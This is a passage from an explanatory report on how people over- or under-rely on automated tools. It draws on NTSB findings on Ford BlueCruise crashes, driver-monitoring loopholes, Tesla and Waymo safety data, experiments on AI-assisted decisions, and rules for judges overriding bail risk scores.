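The Mach-E's driver monitoring system starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road and issues an alert after 5 seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes. But in most situations, a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds and never get an alert.

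The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen were much shorter than that, and each was under the 2-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car device. The problem was that he glanced often and saw little in between. Including the long glances that set off the two alerts, he looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds. (The NTSB puts this time within the last 30 seconds, but the first long glance began earlier.) Yet the system classified him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

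Europe's car-testing program, Euro NCAP, has a stricter standard for its top ratings. A car must warn a driver who looks away for more than 3 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. Such a rule might have given the San Antonio driver another warning, though he had already received two and gone back to the screen.

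In Philadelphia the system recorded that the driver was looking through the windshield for the whole five seconds. Investigators tested this by seating a man in a similar car in the same position, with a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield", whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can measure the direction of his eyes but can't detect an object between the wheel and the windshield.

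The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring systems warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding according to the road, the traffic and what the system can handle. It asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have similar monitoring, record crashes and automatically report them to the manufacturer. It recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue design guidelines, including maximum speeds for these systems.

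Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current radar and cameras to identify a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it at night and at highway speed. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore any object that its sensors have never detected moving. Otherwise, Ford said, the car might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake suddenly in traffic. Ford considers its approach to false alarms consistent with the rest of the industry.

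That defense reasonably explains the braking, but it makes the weak monitoring harder to excuse. If the designers know the car will probably not stop for a parked vehicle at 75 mph, the driver's attention is the only protection left. The NTSB does credit Ford with restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways and with using a camera to monitor drivers, since some manufacturers have relied only on steering-wheel pressure.

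Better automatic braking may eventually reduce the harm from inattention. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at speeds up to 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculates that if a car going 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. By one estimate, the lower impact speed would cut the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

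### Why informed drivers stop watching

In the complacency experiments described earlier, people monitored a reliable system poorly when they had something else to do. Monitoring is even harder for drivers because the events they must catch are extremely rare.

The NTSB cites two laboratory experiments on detecting road hazards. In Wolfe and colleagues (2019), half of the road scenes contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about a quarter of a second of video to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older participants needed a little under half a second. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes. After brief views, participants missed 57% of them, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious.

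These misses result partly from sensible expectations. An ambiguous shape may well be a hazard if half of all scenes contain one, but if only one scene in 100 does, the evidence has to be 99 times as strong to make a hazard equally likely. A stopped car in the middle lane of a highway is much rarer than that, so the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second glances may have been even less useful than the experiment suggests. But a driver who keeps looking has an advantage over someone watching a brief clip, because a stationary car looks larger as the driver approaches it.

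Drivers who see a hazard may still fail to avoid it. Victor and colleagues (2018), also cited by the NTSB, had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it, and neither reminders to supervise nor instructions about the system's limits prevented this. These drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the object. A better eye-tracking camera would not catch this mistake, because the drivers were already watching the road.

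Experience can make drivers less careful. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed people who drove cars with partial automation for four weeks. With a system that kept the car centered in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. In a 2025 study, Reagan and colleagues found that drivers did considerably more activities unrelated to driving with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. Bainbridge described the same pattern in industrial plants, where better automation made the supervisor's job harder.

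A driver's own record can't justify that much confidence. Suppose the San Antonio driver had covered all of his 11,970 miles on BlueCruise without a serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, the highest failure rate consistent with that record is about 3 divided by the number of miles, or one failure every 4,000 miles. A system that failed that often could seem dependable for months but would be far too unreliable to leave unwatched.

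Even people paid to monitor automation can stop paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and intervene when needed, had been looking at a phone. Driverless taxis no longer have an operator in the car, but every owner of a Level 2 car has to do a similar job without an operator's training or pay.

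Partial automation's help with steering should prevent at least a few crashes if drivers supervise it as carefully as they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, looked for this effect in Nissans and BMWs. According to the NTSB, cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. Inattention may have offset a real benefit, or the benefit may have been small to begin with. The cars were also old, from model years 2013 to 2019.

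### Tesla, comma.ai and the drivers who fall asleep

Regulators are examining similar failures at other companies. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name. The agency is concerned that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). A separate investigation, which began in October 2025, covers more than 50 reports of traffic violations of a kind that a driver could prevent only by noticing the car's mistake in time. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on.

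In September 2026, NHTSA also began investigating comma.ai, whose device adds partial automation to cars that people already own. Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026) reports that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles and that 11 other people were injured. One of the fatal crashes seems to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage by TechCrunch. A Toyota hit an empty police car with its warning lights flashing, killing two back-seat passengers. The Toyota had a modified version of comma.ai's software, so the company's own version may not have caused the crash. But comma.ai's website warns that a stopped vehicle in the lane can affect its system's performance, a limitation similar to the Fords'.

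Some drivers seem to have stopped supervising. Claims Journal reports that NBC News found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla. A member of Congress cited the videos in a September letter asking the government to act. The videos show that the safeguards can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people rarely post videos of attentive drivers.

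Crash counts are a poor guide to which company's customers rely too much on their cars. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. The NTSB concludes that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes. To compare companies, even a complete count would need to be divided by the miles driven with each system on.

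### Believing the system is on

A driver can also have a reasonable opinion of a system and forget to check whether it is running. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years and said he used to have "zero worries" at 20 mph on the automated system. In August 2026 he told reporters that he had wrongly assumed it was on when he bent down to pick up his phone. His car veered into oncoming traffic, and the crash left him with broken bones and a concussion, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*.

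This would be over-reliance even if the software were perfect, because the system he was relying on was off. Years of good results make the error more likely, since a driver who expects the car to steer has less reason to check the icon that shows the system is on.

The icon can also change quickly. Less than two minutes before the Philadelphia crash, the Ford went from standby to off, back to standby, then to a mode that required hands on the wheel and finally to hands-free mode, within 27 seconds. The driver's eyes were off the road when the first three of these modes were recorded. The data don't show which changes she made and which the car made by itself. The car steers in much the same way in the last two modes, so a driver can't tell from its movement alone whether to hold the wheel.

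### Switching off the warnings

Some drivers make the opposite mistake and turn off systems that could help them. Reagan and colleagues (2018) checked cars brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but systems that warn about or correct lane drift were on in only 51%. Parasuraman and Riley's account of false alarms could explain the difference. A lane warning may sound many times a week for a driver who drifts slightly or changes lanes without signaling, while a collision warning should be rare. The dealership checks couldn't establish why owners had switched systems off, and some may simply have disliked the noise or the tug on the wheel.

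Whether leaving a feature off counts as under-reliance depends on how much the feature improves safety. The NTSB cites good evidence that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking prevent crashes, so a driver who disables them gives up protection. But a driver who never uses BlueCruise may lose only convenience, given the IIHS results for partial automation.

Ford's 65 mph cutoff also affects how drivers rely on the car. Drivers might stop using the cruise control if it braked for every doubtful object, but a system that almost never brakes by mistake gives them little reason to doubt it. Fords turn automatic emergency braking back on every time the car starts, so a driver who switches it off in annoyance is without it only until the next start.

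### Distrust of driverless cars

Many people distrust fully self-driving cars. In a February 2025 survey by AAA, the US motoring association, only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten were afraid to.

Waymo, the best-known driverless service, has a good safety record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that were serious enough to report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

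To make the comparison, the researchers read descriptions of Waymo's crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The human figures include only crashes that police recorded. People don't report every crash they should, so this method may understate Waymo's advantage, although the judgments about individual crashes could be wrong in either direction. The 68% covers crashes of all kinds, most of them minor, and does not estimate how many deaths the cars would prevent.

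An average like this is more useful to someone deciding whether to ride than to the driver of a Level 2 car. A Waymo passenger can't choose when to rely on the car during a trip, only whether to take the trip in it. To match the Waymo, a person who drives instead would have to crash less than about a third as often as the average driver. Some people may manage that, since the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. But for most people, fear of crashing is a poor reason to refuse the ride. They may have other reasons, such as price or privacy.

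### When the override is the danger

A driver who takes control from the automation doesn't necessarily make the car safer. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). NHTSA announced an investigation three days later, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

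In July, however, the NTSB said in preliminary findings that the car's data showed the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

The pedal data don't show why the driver pressed the accelerator fully. He may have wanted to go faster, mistaken it for the brake, or pressed it for some other reason, so the crash is not evidence that he distrusted the software. It does show why an override shouldn't count as a successful human check merely because the person took control.

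The earlier advice to override a Level 2 system on suspicion alone therefore applies to slowing down, not to accelerating. A car at 70 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and in the Fords, pressing the accelerator can also override automatic emergency braking. A designer could reasonably let drivers override the automation easily with the brake but ask for confirmation before a sudden full acceleration on a residential street. This check would need exceptions because drivers sometimes have to accelerate hard to escape danger.

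Crashes like this one also complicate the statistics. Manufacturers must report a crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A database of such crashes therefore includes both crashes in which the driver failed to take over and crashes that the driver caused after taking over.

### Why trust in one system does not carry over

Waymo's safety record is not evidence that a privately owned car can drive itself. Teoh and colleagues say their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied. It is appropriate to relax in a robotaxi but dangerous to do so while driving a Level 2 car such as the Mach-E.

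The distinction may become harder to remember. The Associated Press reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, is preparing to make hundreds of thousands of Teslas already on the road fully automatic. If that happens, owners who have learned to supervise their cars will have to learn when they no longer need to, perhaps in the same car and on the same route.

Drivers' over-trust also varies between Level 2 systems. An IIHS survey cited by the NTSB asked owners of cars from three manufacturers how comfortable they were treating their systems as fully self-driving. Between 12% and 52% of each manufacturer's owners were comfortable doing so, although none of the systems was self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated activities at the wheel. The survey can't show how much of these differences came from the cars' design, from advertising or from the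 kind of person who buys each brand. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists surveyed thought advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for that survey, which measured opinions rather than effects on drivers.

Even within one car, drivers' trust has to be specific, as described earlier, to each feature and speed. The Mach-E's emergency braking can respond to other vehicles at any speed the car can reach, but to pedestrians only up to 50 mph. Its cruise control may slow for a stationary car at 60 mph but is designed not to do so at 70 mph. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention the 65 mph cutoff for stationary vehicles. A driver could read the manual carefully,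 see the car stop behind a line of traffic at lower speeds, and reasonably expect it to do the same on the highway.

Safety ratings can mislead in the same way. The Mach-E did well in tests of its collision warning and emergency braking. But the US tests of automatic braking for a stopped vehicle went no faster than 25 mph, and the European ones no faster than about 50 mph. A buyer who relied on those ratings when driving at 75 mph would have been trusting the system at a speed the tests didn't cover.

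## What helps people rely on a tool at the right times?

People usually decide better with a tool than without one, but worse than either the person or the tool alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. On average, people with an AI tool scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of people alone and the tool alone.

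Combinations did gain when the people were better at the task than the tool. They then scored 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the tool was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the tool alone. One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | Tool alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
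| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks left room for improvement, since if people and the tool made unrelated errors, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the hotel reviews and 95% of the time on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In most of the evidence on predicting missed hearings and new arrests, judges are more like the people who assessed hotel reviews than those who classified birds, though Dane County was an exception.

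Newer tools show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and did small checks themselves. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The analysis leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it doesn't cover tools like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

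An intervention can narrow this gap by making people follow a good tool more often, or by helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the second improves discrimination, which raises the sum of RAIR (accepting corrections) and RSR (resisting wrong advice). A general change in trust raises one rate and lowers the other. Raees and Papangelis found no intervention that worked reliably across the experiments they reviewed. Seven experiments reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

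### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a tool so that people have to think about a case before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only on request. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

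When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison groups followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing groups. Forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%. But people without the AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

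Accuracy across all the meals was about the same without forcing (56%) as with it (57%). These figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so forcing seems to have made people more skeptical of good advice as well as bad. If people reacted the same way to a better tool, forcing would lower their overall accuracy once the tool was wrong in fewer than about one case in five. This suggests that forcing suits mediocre tools better than good ones, though the threshold is rough because it depends on small differences between averages.

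Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. The benefit varied more between groups on the harder measure, which required choosing the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on this measure, while others improved from 3% to 6%, a difference that could have been chance. In court, a 30-second delay per case would add 25 minutes to a morning of 50 cases.

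A newer trial suggests that over-reliance depends on the kind of thinking people are asked to do. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify a plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better, and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a court or company that chose a design by asking its users could pick one that reduces over-reliance less.

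Hiding the tool's conclusion is another way to make people work out the answer themselves. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) with 400 people, who answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. After a first answer, everyone saw advice from a language model, GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. This group resisted bad advice more often on both tasks, but took much longer and, by one measure, also rejected more good advice about the jars.

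The simplest form of forcing for judges would be to record a provisional decision before opening the risk score. The evidence is mixed. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, deciding first brought people closer to the right level of reliance but made them slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the tool. Deciding first also gives people an opinion to defend, which could help where staff accept whatever the tool shows but do harm where they already reject most of its corrections.

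### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations often make a tool's advice more persuasive without helping people notice when the tool has reasoned badly. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a large experiment in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive and answered law school admission questions. It used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other.

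On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not improve on this, with accuracy at 88%. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but for the beer reviews and law school questions they tended to lower it when the AI was wrong. They did not have this second effect on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

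Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. It supported only the AI's answer when confidence was high, and added the case for the alternative when confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer improves accuracy only if the person then finds a better one.

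Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that most explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first study, the AI was wrong 20% of the time. Some people saw only its chosen exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

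In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were slow to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance and increased accuracy. The same route written out as "left, left, up" and so on was harder to check, and people who saw it followed more wrong advice than those who saw the highlighted version. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. These results fit the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. They are also good evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because accuracy rose along with resistance to wrong advice.

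But errors are unusually easy to see in a maze. A highlighted route through a wall is certainly wrong, while no list of risk factors can prove that a defendant will miss court. A judge can still check the tool's inputs. If a report showed each conviction next to the record it came from, a judge or defense lawyer could quickly find one that belonged to someone else. An explanation of why past convictions predict new arrests would take longer to read and reveal fewer mistakes.

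The task matters in newer work too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three experiments in which explanations written by a language model gave the best results on law school questions but not on abstract visual puzzles. People can check a verbal argument against the text, but a verbal description of a visual pattern may be no easier to check than the pattern itself.

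Explanations may also work better when people learn whether their answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given any participants the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored about 0.3 above, though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave immediate feedback and still found no benefit from explanations.

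### Confidence, warnings and training

A tool's confidence in each case might show people which of its answers are doubtful, which its overall accuracy can't do. Several recent experiments found that people respond to this confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved people's reliance, while written and visual explanations did not. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low confidence made people agree with the AI less and take longer to diagnose. High confidence slightly lowered their performance, probably because they checked less.

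Displaying the AI's confidence has a less reliable effect on decisions. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between experiments that displayed confidence and those that did not. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which displaying confidence improved trust calibration but was not enough to improve joint decisions. Bansal and colleagues' strong result with beer reviews doesn't isolate the effect of displaying confidence, because every group that used the AI also saw its confidence.

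One reason may be that users need to know how likely they are to be right themselves, as well as how confident the tool is. If a tool is 60% sure of an answer, a user who would be right 55% of the time in such cases should still follow it, but one who would be right 75% of the time should not. People often misjudge their own accuracy, so seeing a low number can lead them to replace a doubtful answer with a worse one. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their answer rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen well.

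A risk score already gives judges a rough indication of confidence if the report prints the success rate beside it. This helps only if the rates are accurate for the judge's county, so local validation may do more than a new display to help judges rely on the score at the right times.

A confidence number must also measure the chance that the answer is wrong. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, one group saw advice with color marking the words the language model had been least sure of generating, which is a different measure. On the law school questions, people who saw the marks resisted bad advice more often, but they also seemed to accept good advice less often.

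A plain warning did slightly better. It began "Remember to verify this information" and appeared with both right and wrong advice. On the law school questions, it was the only one of the three interventions that significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. It may have led them to read more carefully, though it's hard to see how an identical message could show them which answers were wrong. The warning didn't bring this improvement on the jar task, and Bo and colleagues made enough comparisons that the one improvement could be due to chance. They point out that people learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

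Training can be more specific than a warning because it can teach people where a tool fails, but the evidence reported earlier suggests that it prevents only some errors. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission in Skitka's flight simulator, and instructions about the system's limits didn't stop drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track from hitting an obstacle. Training seems most useful when people can see that they are in a situation the tool handles badly. A judge who has learned that the PSA doesn't measure danger to a particular partner is reminded of this by every domestic violence charge, but a driver gets no similar cue when a car's sensors have missed something.

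### Letting people adjust the forecast

The best-known remedy for under-reliance is to give people some control over the tool's answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between their own forecasts of students' standardized test scores and an imperfect model's. In one study, 47% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to two percentile points, and raising the limit to ten did not make the model more popular. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

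Letting users adjust a forecast by up to two points raises reliance, but it doesn't help them tell good forecasts from bad ones. The limit keeps users from doing much harm to a good forecast, but it also keeps them from correcting a very bad one when they know something important that the model doesn't (a "broken-leg" exception). For example, if the model puts a student at the 80th percentile and the user knows that the student was ill on the day of the test, a two-point adjustment is too small to help.

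The remedy therefore suits tools that are clearly better than their users and tasks with numerical answers. A judge choosing between release and detention can make small adjustments only to the conditions of release. Being able to add a reminder call or drop an office visit may make the judge more willing to accept a recommendation to release. This is a reasonable extension of the experiment, but it wasn't tested there.

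### Giving each case to the better decision-maker

All of these remedies ask the user to spot the tool's errors one at a time. An alternative is to decide beforehand which cases the tool will handle and which the person will. Suppose a tool and a person would have these results on 1,000 cases:

| Kind of case | Cases | Tool right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 602 | 476 |
| Unusual | 300 | 198 | 225 |
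| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 701 |

Sending the ordinary cases to the tool and the unusual ones to the person gives 827 right decisions, and the person doesn't have to recognize any of the tool's errors. But the gain depends on telling the two kinds of case apart in advance, and on the person being better than the tool at the unusual ones. If the person were right in only 180 of the unusual cases, it would be best to give every case to the tool.

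By 2023, few experiments had tested assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. Only three of the 106 experiments in the first meta-analysis did so. In those three, people and AI together scored 0.22 standard deviations above the better of the two alone, but with so few results this could easily be chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labor had significantly better results than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

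Rambachan's simulation with New York court data offers some indirect support. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases with very high or very low predicted risk was safer than letting it decide all of them. A court could apply this idea and still leave every decision to judges. Staff could prepare a standard release order for defendants with the lowest scores, and the court could use the time saved to hold longer hearings for those in the middle range, where an extra fact is more likely to change the best decision.

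Routing cases between people and the tool has drawbacks. People who see only unusual cases may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The division of cases also has to change when the tool or the caseload changes. Finding out whether people or the tool handle a type of case better requires outcome data for both, which courts lack for the people they detain.

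### Rules for overriding a score

Courts and agencies can also regulate overrides by requiring written reasons, limiting the number of overrides, listing the permitted exceptions, or telling staff how past overrides turned out. Researchers have tested these measures far less than screens and explanations. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found 96 papers, published from 1992 onward, on attempts to calibrate people's trust. All the studies took place online or in a laboratory rather than in the field.

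The earlier example of 100 overrides in 1,000 cases shows why the type of rule matters. Of the 10 overrides based on a clear special fact, 8 were right, compared with 27 of the 90 ordinary disagreements. The table is based on the assumptions that a limit on the number of overrides blocks both kinds equally, and that requiring written reasons stops 80% of the ordinary overrides and 20% of the special ones.

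| Rule | Overrides that remain | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 770 |
| Limit of 50 | 50 | 785 |
| Written reasons | 26 | about 798 |
| List that admits only the clear special facts | 10 | 806 |
| No overrides allowed | 0 | 800 |

Limiting overrides helps here only because most of them are bad. A limit would do equal harm to someone whose overrides were mostly good. The evidence from the mid-Atlantic city is also a reason not to limit overrides, since the better judges there overrode the tool about as often as the others.

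*Written reasons* have the most support from practice, though nobody designed that practice as a test. The contrast between Virginia's two kinds of advice suggests that having to write a reason reduces overrides, but it doesn't show that the prevented overrides were bad ones. A tired judge may drop a justified override to avoid the paperwork, and a confident judge can always write "seriousness of the offense". Requiring a reason that someone else can check, such as one documented in a jail record, would come closer to Meehl's standard for a broken leg.

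A *list of permitted exceptions* is the only one of these rules aimed directly at discrimination. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends limiting departures to certain kinds of case, but this is advice, not a tested result. Broken-leg exceptions are facts too rare for anyone to have listed, so a sensible list would include an "other" category that requires a checkable fact and a supervisor's agreement. However, requiring a supervisor's approval in Allegheny County may have discouraged some hotline workers from acting on their doubts about a wrong score.

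*Feedback on past overrides* could teach people which of their reasons are sound. Angelova and colleagues recommend a version of it for judges, and the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues makes the idea more plausible. But they warn that people learn poorly when feedback is late, noisy or missing important facts, and bail decisions have all three problems. The outcome may take months, and it can't be observed for someone who stays in jail.

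Small samples also make it hard for judges to learn from their own overrides. Suppose a judge releases 20 people against the tool's advice and 30% of them miss court. The margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the judge can learn almost nothing from this record. Even with 100 such releases, the margin is about nine points. A court could learn more by pooling its judges' overrides and grouping them by reason. It might find that defendants released because they had a steady job did better than others with the same score, while those released because they seemed sorry did not. Written reasons would make this analysis possible, which may be a better argument for them than their power to discourage overrides.

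The design of a recommendation can also change how often judges depart from it. Albright's Kentucky study shows that a recommendation can shift decisions even when it adds no information. This makes it a way to increase reliance in general rather than to help judges decide which cases should be exceptions.

### Keeping drivers ready to take over

For a Level 2 car, it is reasonable to try to make drivers more attentive all the time, even if this doesn't help them tell when the car is about to fail. A driver who watches the road while the car is doing well loses only some comfort, whereas a judge who is too skeptical of a risk score makes worse decisions.

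Most partially automated driving systems start with a reminder to pay attention and make it more urgent if the driver doesn't respond. Drivers can learn to respond to the reminders without paying attention. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for about a month. During that time, first reminders became more frequent and escalated ones became rarer. The drivers had apparently learned how long they could look away and how to respond before the reminders escalated. Counting only the escalated reminders would have made the drivers seem increasingly attentive.

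A better monitor can close some of these loopholes. For its top ratings, Euro NCAP requires monitors to add up short glances away from the road, unlike the Ford system in San Antonio, which let drivers clear the count with a quick look ahead.

IIHS began rating such safeguards in March 2024. Of the first 14 systems it tested, it rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. A good rating requires a system to:

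- monitor both the driver's eyes and hands
- use several kinds of alert that escalate quickly
- slow the car if the driver still doesn't respond, and then lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip
- refuse to work if the seat belt is unfastened or automatic emergency braking is off
- let the driver steer without switching the system off, and leave decisions about lane changes to the driver

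The lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to alerts whether or not they worry about crashing. Its drawback is that a driver who has just ignored every alert must now do all the driving. If the driver was drowsy, the car should stop somewhere safe before the lockout begins. The rating covers features that ought to keep drivers engaged, but a system can have all of them without evidence that it prevents crashes.

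A perfect attention monitor wouldn't have helped the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track, because they were already watching the obstacle. To prevent such crashes, either the car has to brake or the driver has to know that it won't. A maker can also restrict when and where the system operates, which is the equivalent of routing for driving. Ford already limits hands-free driving to mapped highways, and could also limit it to speeds at which the car's cruise control may still react to a stationary vehicle. Drivers would lose some convenience but wouldn't have to know the cutoff speed.

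## Can the law count on a person to catch a tool's mistakes?

Courts and lawmakers often accept an imperfect tool on the condition that a person makes the final decision. They assume this person will notice when the tool is wrong and act on it. The hotline workers in Allegheny County often avoided being misled by wrong scores, but most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they were free to overrule.

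### The same warning on every report

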